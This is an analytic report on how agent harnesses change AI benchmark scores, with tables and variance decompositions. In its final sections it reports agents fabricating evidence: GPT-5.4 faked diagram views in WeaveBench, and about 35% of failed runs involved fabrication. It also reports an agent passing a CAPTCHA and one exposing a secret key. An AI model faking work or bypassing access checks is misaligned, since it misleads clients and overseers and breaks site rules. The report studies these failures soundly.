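| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 24.0% | 0 | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | ALE-Claw | 23.0% | 1 | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenClaw | 21.1% | 0 | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Cursor | 20.7% | 1 | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Droid | 19.1% | 1 | 11.3% |
| Opus 4.7 | Cursor | 20.4% | 1 | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.7 | ALE-Claw | 18.4% | 0 | 7.9% |
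| Opus 4.7 | OpenClaw | 15.1% | 0 | 4.3% |
| Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 13.2% | 0 | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenClaw | 20.5% | 0 | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | ALE-Claw | 11.8% | 0 | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 7.2% | 0 | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5's scores with the best and worst of five harnesses differed by 4.9 percentage points, or seven to eight tasks. Some of that difference is probably luck. The researchers built ALE-Claw, a harness that came within a point of Codex, from a personal assistant program called OpenClaw. They removed features that a single test task does not need, such as scheduled prompts and plug-ins, which shortened the instructions to the model by about 65% without lowering GPT-5.5's score.

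Opus 4.7 passed 31 tasks in Cursor and 20 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. If the two harnesses were equally good, the chance of a gap this large would be between 0.1% and 16%, depending on how many tasks the model passed in both. The real chance is somewhat higher because this comparison uses the best and worst of four harnesses. Higher spending does not explain the gaps for Opus 4.7 either. The model passed eight more tasks in ALE-Claw than in Claude Code, and the whole set cost $1,164 in ALE-Claw and $1,928 in Claude Code.

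The July comparison on the Remote Labor Index may have favored OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which ran in Codex CLI, over Anthropic's models, which ran in Claude Code. On Agents' Last Exam, Codex was the strongest of five harnesses for GPT-5.5, while Claude Code was the weakest of four for Opus 4.7. If Cursor had helped Opus 4.8 as much as it helped Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 would have passed about 31 freelance projects instead of 20. That estimate is generous, since the critic and the other July additions may have made up for whatever Claude Code lacked.

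GPT-5.4 has the largest gap in the table. It passed 20.5% of tasks in OpenClaw and 7.2% in Codex, and that difference of 13.3 points is too large to be luck. Sun and colleagues put the effect of changing the harness at 4.9 to 7.2 points, but they calculated it only for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. In Codex, GPT-5.4 also earned no credit on the 38 hardest tasks, although it averaged 7% to 8% in the other two harnesses. The lack of any partial credit looks more like a technical fault than weaker work, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm that.

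No harness made much difference to the number of passes on the hardest tier. Every entry is either zero or one, so Cursor's apparent advantage over Claude Code there is a single task. Zero passes in 38 attempts also fits a true pass rate of up to about 8%, so this tier could not show a small improvement, though it would have shown a large one. If these models had the skills for the hardest jobs and most harnesses kept them from using those skills, at least one harness should have produced more than one pass.

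A smaller comparison ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in four harnesses on 105 tasks that run on Linux, without access to the graphical desktop. The model passed 9.0% of the tasks in OpenHands, 11.9% in Terminus, 13.2% in Hermes and 13.3% in ForgeCode. OpenHands is the command-line harness behind several of the first Remote Labor Index scores, and it may have lowered the scores of the 2025 models too. A proportional gain as large as Sonnet's from OpenHands to ForgeCode would have raised GPT-5 from four freelance projects to six.

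Newer models score higher on this benchmark, but the published figures are not directly comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 48.7% for Claude Fable 5. Sun and colleagues reported a full-pass rate of 22.0% for Fable 5, so OpenAI is probably using a different measure, such as average credit.

### Software repair and customer service

Some of the largest harness effects appear in software engineering tests. Zhang and colleagues, who argue that test results should disclose the harness, collected examples from public leaderboards. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of changes to real software projects, in a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point gain is nearly twice the 4.9-point gap between the first and sixth models in SEAL.

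The two harnesses differ in how they run commands, which tools they offer and what they show the model, so the 9.5 points cannot be attributed to any one feature. A more controlled comparison on the same benchmark added only WarpGrep, a search agent that finds relevant code for the main agent, and scores rose by 2.1 to 2.2 points.

The gaps are much larger on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models in more than one harness. Zhang and colleagues cite its results on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task version of the software repair test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, a harness built for such work, and 34% in a generalist harness. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and OpenAI's o4-mini lost nearly 48 points. Even on 50 tasks, differences this large are very unlikely to be luck. They show how much a model can lose in an unsuitable harness, but not how much it can gain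 when a good harness is replaced with a better one.

In other examples from the same collection, someone had tuned the harness for the test or the model. Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent and 72% to 75% in a harness from its developer, xAI. An automated search for better harness code raised GPT-5.4's score from 69.7% to 77.0% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The software company Vercel raised an agent's success rate from 80% to 100% by cutting its tools from 15 to two.

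These cases show that large effects are possible, but they may not be typical. A company has a reason to publish a 14-point gain from rewriting its harness, but usually has no reason to publish a rewrite that gained nothing. Zhang and colleagues were also looking for evidence of large effects.

A small experiment on τ-bench avoids that kind of selection because it reports every combination of model and harness. The benchmark simulates customer service, with an AI model playing the customer, and checks whether the agent leaves the store's database in the right state. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, by a different group (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026), ran three models in all four harnesses that come with τ-bench. Each combination attempted the same 15 retail tasks once.

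| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o's scores differ by up to 0.267 between harnesses, or four tasks out of 15. It ties with Sonnet 4.6 in one harness and comes last in another, so the models' ranking depends on the harness. But when the researchers repeated one of Sonnet 4.6's runs unchanged, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867. This increase, due to chance alone, was half the largest difference between harnesses, and no single model's differences between harnesses were statistically significant.

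The most convincing result is that ReAct came last for all three models. The best harness did better than ReAct on 15 task results and worse on five. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time, but that figure overstates the evidence because it counts the same 15 tasks three times, once per model, and compares only the best and worst harnesses. ReAct is probably somewhat worse on these tasks, but 15 tasks are too few to show by how much.

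### A puzzle benchmark where memory makes the difference

ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent into unfamiliar puzzle games without telling it the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many levels the agent solves and how few actions it needs compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness and 38.3% in OpenAI's own.

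The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarizes the model's earlier work when the record gets too long. With these two changes, the model also produced about a sixth as much text.

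OpenAI had a commercial interest in a better score, but ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, later found a similar effect with a newer model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares a standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects, with a "provider adapter" that preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. The tests used a set of games that ARC Prize does not fully publish.

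| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

More reasoning helped a lot in the standard harness, apart from an odd result at the lowest setting, but it made little difference with the adapter. One interpretation is that in the standard harness the model used its extra reasoning to reconstruct what it had worked out a few moves earlier. Retained reasoning cannot fully explain the adapter's effect, though, because the adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points with reasoning effort set to "none," when there should be little private reasoning to preserve. Access to the conversation itself probably matters too.

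The gap has persisted in the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. The model scored 70.3% in the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026). ARC Prize's *Results* lists it at 100%, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that it reached that score only with the adapter.

Comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates progress. OpenAI printed GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% from the adapted harness beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the standard one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* drew attention to Astra's score of 62.7% in the standard harness. If that harness stayed the same between the two tests, the new model still accounts for about 55 points of the 92-point rise.

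ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which harness is fair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize defended its standard approach by saying that provider-specific settings would make comparisons unfair. ARC Prize also argues that a truly general AI should manage with a minimal interface. OpenAI replies, in effect, that nobody uses its models that way. OpenAI's approach is better for predicting which paid projects an agent can complete, because a client would use the product with its memory switched on. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

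### Where specialized harnesses made no difference

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests whether the harnesses that AI companies build for their own models beat METR's simpler ones. It compares Claude Opus 4.5's performance in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5's in Codex and in Triframe. METR uses the test tasks, most of them software tasks, to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person.

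The four harnesses work quite differently. METR's ReAct is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and takes another. In Triframe, before every step, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and another group rates the proposals. The harness then carries out the best one. Codex is also a simple loop, but with longer instructions and a better tool for editing files. Claude Code lets the main agent start helper agents to search through code or plan. Codex and Claude Code, the two commercial products, both tell the model to keep a to-do list on long jobs.

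METR randomly resampled its results many times and recalculated the time horizons to account for chance in which tasks were in the test. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, which is nearly a tie. Codex, the simpler commercial loop, beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it looked somewhat worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. METR had also seen no major improvement in earlier trials with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

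METR checked for several flaws in its test that could have caused the null result. It read transcripts of tasks on which the commercial harnesses did much worse than its own, and found that the scoring program had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks. METR rescored those answers. It was also concerned that Claude Code needed more tokens than ReAct, but raising the limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the time horizon.

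METR noticed behaviors that may have hurt the commercial products' performance. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, although there was no user to respond. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes completed its to-do list, found that the result was poor and submitted it anyway. In several runs of a task that limited queries, it used most of its queries on a script that did not print the answers. Companies design these products for people who check in and correct the agent, which neither METR's tests nor the Remote Labor Index allows.

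METR found no significant difference between the harnesses, but the uncertainty in the time horizons could hide a modest gain. METR also thinks that small changes, such as a prompt against giving up early, would help its versions of Claude Code and Codex. It tested only two models, and most of the tasks involved software rather than design or animation.

METR's result seems to conflict with SWE-bench Pro, where the same model, Opus 4.5, scored 9.5 points higher with Claude Code than with SEAL, a standard harness for comparing many models. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, which is also general-purpose, but it gave both harnesses the same token budget and inspected the failures. The kinds of tasks also differed. The most likely explanation is that Claude Code is a good harness for Opus 4.5 on software, but a well-run simple loop can be just as good.

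### Why some harness changes matter much more than others

A harness has to turn the model's text into actions, and an error in this step can waste work that is otherwise correct. One of the τ-bench harnesses ends the whole task if the model writes a tool request in the wrong format, while another allows the same mistake. A model that is competent at customer service but often makes formatting errors would do badly in the stricter harness. This does not seem to have hurt the three models in the experiment, since each got its best score, or tied for it, in the strict harness. The rejected answers that METR found were a similar problem in the scoring program. Such faults can change scores a lot, but they are usually easy to fix once someone reads the transcripts.

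Losing memory is more damaging because the model cannot always make up for it. On ARC-AGI-3, even GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort scored 36 points lower in the standard harness than with the adapter. The commercial harnesses in Agents' Last Exam, by contrast, have become similar. Sun and colleagues describe a common design with a main loop, a set of tools, helper agents and a routine that clears old tool results, then summarizes older steps, and finally truncates the record. Switching between these harnesses takes nothing essential away from the model, which probably explains why most of the score differences there were modest.

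Freelance projects can take an agent hundreds of steps, so how a harness shortens the record of earlier steps could matter more than it does on short tasks. A summary may record that the agent tried and failed to attach the earbud's stem, but omit why it failed. OpenAI describes this weakness in its own products and has added an experimental feature to Codex that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of its work. Such features could improve results on long jobs, even in harnesses that already use compaction.

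Harnesses also differ in how much of the job they do themselves. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues showed this with ComtradeBench, a test in which an agent must download trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and submit a clean list. One harness handled the downloading, retries, duplicates and submission, and all seven models submitted identical, perfect lists. When the models had to do those steps themselves, in five runs each of one task, four of them, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5, still had perfect scores. GPT-4o fell from 1.0 to 0.4, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B fell to zero.

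A harness that handles a routine step therefore helps weak models a great deal but doesn't help strong ones. This benefit should shrink as models improve, and it is limited to steps that a programmer can specify in advance. A program can retry a download or count the clips in a folder, but no fixed rule will make a crude 3D model look professional. Many failures on the Remote Labor Index were quality problems like this one.

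Training a model for a particular harness could make the two work better together than their separate performance would suggest. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately before each action, with their earlier reasoning still visible and compaction when the record gets long. The models therefore get little practice working in a harness that discards that reasoning. OpenAI also sells a variant called GPT-5-Codex, which METR thought might use Codex much better than the ordinary GPT-5 it tested, but METR doubted that the variant would more than double the time horizon.

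Agents' Last Exam includes five comparisons between a developer's own harness and OpenClaw, which is not tied to any of the developers. If training a model for its developer's product were decisive, the model should do clearly best in that product.

| Model | Developer's harness | Pass rate there | Pass rate in OpenClaw | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 24.0% | 21.1% | +2.9 |
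| Grok 4.3 | Grok CLI | 6.6% | 4.3% | +2.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 15.8% | 14.1% | +1.7 |
| Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 13.2% | 15.1% | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 7.2% | 20.5% | −13.3 |

Three models scored slightly higher in their developer's harness and two scored lower. GPT-5.4 scored much lower, but its Codex run may have had a fault. The other four differences are within three points and could easily be luck. Models seem to have learned to depend on fairly general features, such as access to their own earlier reasoning, which a third-party harness can also provide. The developer's harness is a sensible first choice for a test of freelance work, but these results give no reason to assume it is the best one without trying another.

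## How can a score be divided between model and harness?

Changing the harness can leave a model's score unchanged or multiply it several times, so a single comparison can't show how much of a typical score difference comes from the harness. Estimating that share requires a crossed design, in which every model runs in every harness on the same tasks, several times each. In the July 2026 tests on the Remote Labor Index, each model ran in only one harness, so Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 could come from the model, the harness, or how well each model worked with its harness.

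### The four parts of a score

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times per pairing. They treat the average score of each run as a sum:

score = grand average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run noise

The grand average is the mean score over all runs. A model's effect is its average score across all harnesses minus the grand average. A harness's effect is its average score across all models minus the grand average. Adding both effects to the grand average gives a predicted score for any pairing, and the interaction is the pairing's actual average minus that prediction. Run noise is the difference between a single run's score and its pairing's average, and it exists because a model's choices are partly random.

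To turn these parts into shares, Wang and colleagues square each one and add up the squares over all runs, so that positive and negative effects don't cancel. If M, H, I and R are the sums for model, harness, interaction and run noise, then

harness share = (H + I) / (M + H + I + R)

The bottom line shows the total variation, which is the sum of every run's squared distance from the grand average. The four sums add up to this total exactly when every pairing has the same number of runs.

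Counting the interaction toward the harness is a choice, because it could also count toward the model. H + I measures how much scores vary when the harness changes and the model stays fixed, while M + I measures how much they vary when the model changes and the harness stays fixed. If both shares included the interaction, they could add up to more than 100%, so "model share" below means M alone, divided by the total.

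Zhang and colleagues compare the two kinds of variation by dividing the average variance across harnesses by the average variance across models. Both averages include the interaction, so the ratio is above one only when H is larger than M. They argue that on long tasks, with comparable frontier models, the harness often matters at least as much as the model. They also ask testers to count how often two models swap ranks when the harness changes.

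### A worked example with two models and two harnesses

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for every pairing of ten models and seven harnesses on a set of office and software tasks. Two of the models and two of the harnesses are enough to show the arithmetic.

| | OpenCode | Goose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.0 | 71.5 | 71.25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.1 | 25.9 | 45.5 |
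| Average | 68.05 | 48.7 | 58.375 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's average is 12.875 points above the grand average, and Qwen's is the same distance below. OpenCode's average is 9.675 points above the grand average, and Goose's is 9.675 below. Adding the effects of Sol and OpenCode to the grand average gives a predicted score of 58.375 + 12.875 + 9.675 = 80.925 for Sol in OpenCode. The actual score is 71.0, so the interaction is −9.925. In a table with two rows and two columns, the interaction has the same size in all four cells, but it is positive in two and negative in the other two.

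Squaring each effect and adding over the four cells gives 663 for the model, 374 for the harness and 394 for the interaction, for a total of 1,431. The model accounts for about 46% of the variation, and the harness and interaction together account for about 54%.

The interaction is large because Goose works well for Sol and badly for Qwen. Yao and colleagues examined 261 of Qwen's runs in each harness to find out why. In Goose, Qwen made 69 calls, on 33 tasks, to tools that did not exist, and all but one of these calls were attempts to read a file. OpenCode has a file-reading tool and Goose doesn't, but other models worked around this by reading text files from the command line. In some other runs, Qwen reached the right decisions and then kept reconsidering the details without writing anything down. The missing tool can't explain most of the 39-point gap, since it came up on only 33 tasks.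 Even on those tasks, it would be reasonable to blame either Goose for lacking an obvious tool or Qwen for not using the command line instead.

The shares change if GLM-5.3 takes Qwen's place. GLM-5.3 scored 70.3 in OpenCode and 68.0 in Goose.

| Models compared | Total variation | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B | 1,431 | 46% | 26% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 | 7 | 61% | 11% | 27% |

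Total variation falls by more than 99%, because all four scores are now within four points of each other. The model share rises to about 61% of this much smaller total, even though the gap between the two models' averages has shrunk from 26 points to two. Both the 46% and the 61% depend on which other systems are in the table, so neither is a fact about Sol, OpenCode or Goose.

The example also leaves out run noise, because Yao and colleagues ran each combination of task, model and harness only once. A single run can't separate luck from the other parts of the score, so luck gets counted in them, particularly in the interaction. Suppose a task's score typically moves by 20 points between identical runs. The average over the 274 tasks behind these scores would then move by about 1.2 points. Sol did 0.5 points better in Goose than in OpenCode, and GLM-5.3 did 2.3 points worse, a contrast of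 2.8 points. Noise of that size in four scores would produce contrasts of about 2.4 points, so the harnesses may not actually affect Sol and GLM-5.3 differently. The contrast with Qwen is nearly 40 points, which is far too large to be luck.

### Ten models in seven harnesses

The full benchmark has 300 tasks, such as cleaning sales data, repairing software and collecting application documents. There are 274 general tasks and 26 multimodal ones, which involve images or other material besides text. Each agent works in an isolated workspace with the same files and a limit of 150 turns. A program then checks the finished files. It divides each task into three to seven modules and gives credit for a module only if every check in it passes. In one sales task, an agent that did everything except the report would score 0.79. Leaking sensitive data or tampering with protected files reduces the whole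 score to zero.

No harness was best for all ten models. The gap between the best and worst harness on the general tasks was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and 39.2 points for Qwen. Models with higher scores tended to vary less between harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen). With only ten models, this is a loose pattern, but it fits the idea that a strong model can compensate for a harness's weaknesses.

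Applying the formula to the published scores shows how much the result depends on the weakest models.

| Models included | Measure | Model | Harness | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | Average score | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B | Average score | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B | Average score | 31% | 28% | 41% |
| All ten | Full-credit rate | 33% | 11% | 56% |

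Excluding Qwen removes most of the interaction, so the model share rises from 51% to 71%. Gemma is the one remaining model that is much weaker than the rest, and excluding it as well lowers the model share to 31%. The harnesses and tasks are the same in all three rows, so an author could use this dataset to report that the model explains either 71% or 31% of agent performance, depending only on whether they included Gemma.

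For paid work, the full-credit rate is the more relevant measure. Yao and colleagues found that about half of all attempts scored at least 0.80 but only a quarter earned full credit. By this measure, even the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, depended on its harness. It completed 32.1% of the general tasks in Hermes and 23.0% in Claude Code, a difference of 25 tasks. Sol's average score in Claude Code was its second highest, but its full-credit rate there was its lowest, so many of those runs must have come close without finishing. Some of the nine-point gap is probably luck, because these are the best and worst results from seven harnesses, with a single run in each.

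Choosing a harness in advance gains less than these spreads suggest. When Yao and colleagues picked a harness for each model on one set of tasks and tested those choices on other tasks, the full-credit rate was 2.5 to 2.7 points higher than with a single shared harness. The average score barely changed. Someone setting up an agent can more realistically expect a gain of under three points than one of nine or 13. Switching from a bad harness would gain more, because the shared harness in this test was already a sensible choice.

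The gaps between harnesses were wider on the 26 multimodal tasks. For every model tested on them, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 14 points, and Kimi-K3 scored 28.1 in Codex and 72.7 in OpenClaw. Averages over 26 tasks are noisy, but noise is unlikely to explain a 45-point gap. The Remote Labor Index consists largely of multimedia work, so harness effects on it may be closer to these than to the single-digit differences on general tasks.

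### Why the larger studies disagree

The strongest published evidence that the model affects the score more than the harness does comes from a much larger test. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, three times each. They tested every model both in Terminus-2, a harness that accepts only typed commands, and in the model developer's own product. After adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark, the gap between the best and worst models was 0.451 on a scale from zero to one, 5.2 times the gap of 0.087 between the best and worst harnesses.

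Much of that ratio comes from the choice of models. The lowest scorer is GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model that would be expected to trail Gemini 3.1 Pro, the highest scorer. Among the three models that Shi and colleagues class as frontier (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4), the range is only 0.106, about 1.2 times the harness range. The harness therefore matters nearly as much as the model when choosing between two leading models, but much less when choosing between a small model and a leading one.

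The calculation also has no interaction term. If a harness helps one model and hurts another by the same amount, its average effect is zero, and the interaction becomes part of the unexplained remainder. Shi and colleagues report signs of an interaction on Harbor-Index, a set of 82 difficult tasks that they selected from the larger collection and ran with newer models. GPT-5.5 passed 28.0% in Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2. Opus 4.8 passed 20.7% in Claude Code and 15.9% in Terminus-2. But Kimi K2.6 did slightly better in Terminus-2, with 8.5% against 6.1% in Claude Code. These gaps amount to seven, four and two tasks, so the last two are weak evidence. The first is large enough to affect a ranking, because GPT-5.5 in Terminus-2 scored below Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

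Wang and colleagues did measure the interaction, and their crossed design gives separate shares for four kinds of medical work.

| Kind of task | Model | Harness | Interaction | Run noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculations | 73.2% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| Finding facts in long patient histories | 47.4% | 25.4% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Clinical data workflows | 36.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 39.8% |
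| Browser work in hospital and insurance systems | 73.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 8.0% |
| Average | 57.5% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 18.2% |

The harness share averages 24%, but it is 40% for long patient histories and 15% for calculations. The models were all mid-sized and open-weight, with 26 billion to 120 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the top agents on the Remote Labor Index.

Some of the interaction in this table is also noise, because the average of three runs still contains luck, which the formula counts as interaction. On the data workflows, where agents rarely passed, run noise of the observed size would by itself produce an interaction share of about 13%, nearly all of the 14.1% in the table. On the other three kinds of task, the interaction is two to four times the amount expected from noise alone. The first Remote Labor Index tests also had very few passes, so a crossed experiment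 at that time would have had trouble telling the effects apart.

The ratio of harness variance to model variance also depends on which models are compared. For long patient histories, it is 0.64 with all five models and 1.45 with the three that Wang and colleagues feature in their main results. They contrast this with a ratio of 7.8 that Zhang and colleagues reported for three frontier models on some software repair tasks.

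Studies also disagree because they count different things as variation. *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, attributes 52.3% of variation to task difficulty and only 15.9% to the configuration, meaning the model and harness together. The remaining 31.8% combines noise with the tendency of some configurations to suit some tasks. The configuration's share is low mainly because the total includes differences between easy and hard tasks, so it doesn't show that model and harness matter little. MedicalHarness removes those differences by averaging over tasks first. Direct swaps in *DeltaScience* show the effects of model and harness more clearly. Moving the model HY4 from one harness to another raised its score by 11.0 points (95% interval 6.7 to 15.4), while replacing HY4 with a different model in the same harness changed the score by 5 to 6 points. Timeouts explain part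 of the harness's effect, but it was still 8.6 points when runs that timed out were excluded.

These results are compatible because the studies compare different sets of models and tasks. The model has the larger effect on scores when a study includes both very weak and very strong models, as in the 54-benchmark test. The harness can have the larger effect when the models are close in ability, as in *DeltaScience* and the eight-model version of the table above. The harness also matters more when the tasks rely on something it manages, such as a patient history too long for the model to process at once.

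### What the harness contributes

Wang and colleagues found that harnesses differed mainly in whether the agent delivered an answer at all, which a harness's share of the score does not show. They compared harnesses on the calculation and patient-history tasks for each of the five models. In nine of these ten comparisons, the proportion of runs with an answer varied more between harnesses than scores did on the questions every harness had answered. One harness, ZeroClaw, hit the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 calculation runs with the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, while Codex and Claude Code usually produced something that could be scored.

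The researchers then built a harness with three features that they could switch off separately, and tested it with two models. Switching off the automatic summaries of earlier steps lowered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on browser work from 0.44 to 0.05, because the history outgrew the space available in 67 of 72 runs. The researchers had deliberately made that space small. At normal settings, the commercial and open-source harnesses needed summaries in only 2% to 5% of runs, so summaries can't explain much of the difference between those harnesses.

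The measured value of planning, a single harness feature, depended on the model. Without a written plan in view, GPT-OSS-120B lost 0.18 points on browser work and typically stopped after 63 turns instead of 176. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored the same on that work with or without a plan.

How well a model and harness work together may also vary by task. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) paired four harnesses with several models on six benchmarks and measured how often agents finished normally with gradable work. Some pairings beat the rate predicted from their model and harness averages on one benchmark and fell short of it on another. A pairing's advantage on software repair is therefore a poor basis for correcting a model's score on freelance animation.

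### Ranking agents is easier than ranking models

People use leaderboards to rank both complete agents and models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examines how well existing leaderboards support each kind of ranking, using 30,859 runs from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and 13 in Harbor-Index.

Their measure, reliability, runs from zero to one. A value near one means that a ranking should hold up under different test conditions. For rankings of models it is

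reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task) / tasks + V(model × harness) / harnesses + V(rest) / (tasks × harnesses)]

where V stands for variance, "tasks" and "harnesses" are the numbers used in the test, and V(model × harness) is the interaction. The harness effect itself is missing because a harness that helps every model equally doesn't change their order.

On the nine leaderboard benchmarks, reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of complete agents, but only 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the models inside them. Much of this difference comes from the interaction between model and harness. The interaction counts as signal when ranking agents because it is part of what makes one agent better than another, but it counts as error when ranking models.

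Adding tasks does little to make model rankings more reliable, because it doesn't reduce the variance from the interaction between model and harness. If that variance equals the model variance and a benchmark uses two harnesses, reliability cannot exceed 1 / (1 + 1/2), or 0.67, even with unlimited tasks. With six harnesses, the maximum would be 0.86. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, a web browsing test that already has 300 tasks, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

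These estimates have wide margins of error. Each benchmark used only two or three harnesses, and 11 of the 13 harnesses appeared on only one benchmark each. Over the whole dataset, Hardy and colleagues put the odds that models differed more than harnesses at about even. Low reliability can also mean that the models are close in ability, which would make them hard to rank in any harness. The study therefore supports caution about model rankings more firmly than it supports any particular estimate of the harness's contribution.

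The researchers found an 84% probability that changing the harness affects which tasks an agent solves more than changing the model does. An agent can therefore get similar total scores with two harnesses while solving different tasks with each.

The 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index are enough to rank agents fairly well, at least when their scores are far apart. Another few hundred projects would make the ranking more precise but would not separate the models from their harnesses. A small test that runs each model in each harness would do more to separate them. This comparison is missing for Opus 4.5 and Fable 5, and making it with three runs per pairing would take ten new runs and roughly 1,370 hours of judging. The testers could reduce those hours by repeating only a random sample of projects.

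## Would access to professional software fix the failures?

Experiments that swap harnesses usually keep the same installed programs, so they can't measure the effect of better software. Freelance clients often want work that a professional would do in Photoshop or Fusion 360, but the Remote Labor Index tests agents on Linux machines that have only substitutes such as GIMP and FreeCAD.

Access to professional software helps only if the agent failed because it lacked access. If a program is missing from the sandbox, installing it solves the problem. If the program is available but the agent has no licence or login, or a website's rules exclude agents, the agent needs permission. If the agent already has the program open but operates it badly, the fix is a better model or a better harness.

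### Absent, forbidden and badly operated software

*WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 114 long tasks on a Linux desktop and published examples of their failures. One task required screenshots from Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, but the sandbox did not have it and blocked new installations. Even a better model could not have produced genuine screenshots there. GPT-5.4 tried 11 times to find or install the program, then left notes explaining why the screenshots were missing.

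In another task, GPT-5.4 had to edit a diagram in the diagram editor draw.io and save eight views of it. The editor opened without trouble. GPT-5.4 used it for the first view, then wrote a script that pasted together pieces of that picture to fake later ones. A more expensive editor would not have helped.

Li and colleagues classified 1,735 failed runs by three models. In about 35% of them, agents had fabricated evidence, as in the draw.io task. Only 30% of these fabrications followed a real technical obstacle, and the rest happened in working environments. Missing or broken software could account for at most about 36% of the failures, even counting every fabrication that followed an obstacle, every failure in using tools, and every run that might have stopped at an obstacle without explanation. The share could be higher on freelance projects, because Li and colleagues tested their tasks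 beforehand and repaired broken ones.

Software that agents aren't allowed to use is harder to study because test builders tend to remove it. When Li and colleagues reran an older benchmark, they dropped eight tasks that required account credentials. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, uses its own copies of 31 websites, partly because real sites block automated visitors. We can therefore learn little from benchmark scores about how often a login or licence requirement would stop an agent at work.

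An agent may also be able to use software that it doesn't have permission to use. In one WeaveBench task, an agent filled in an insurance form and passed a CAPTCHA, a check meant to keep programs out, by dragging a puzzle piece into place. On a real website, that might have broken the rules. A client can give an agent its own account, but this carries some risk. In one *OSWorld 2.0* run, an agent uploaded a software project as instructed and exposed a secret access key that was in one of the files.

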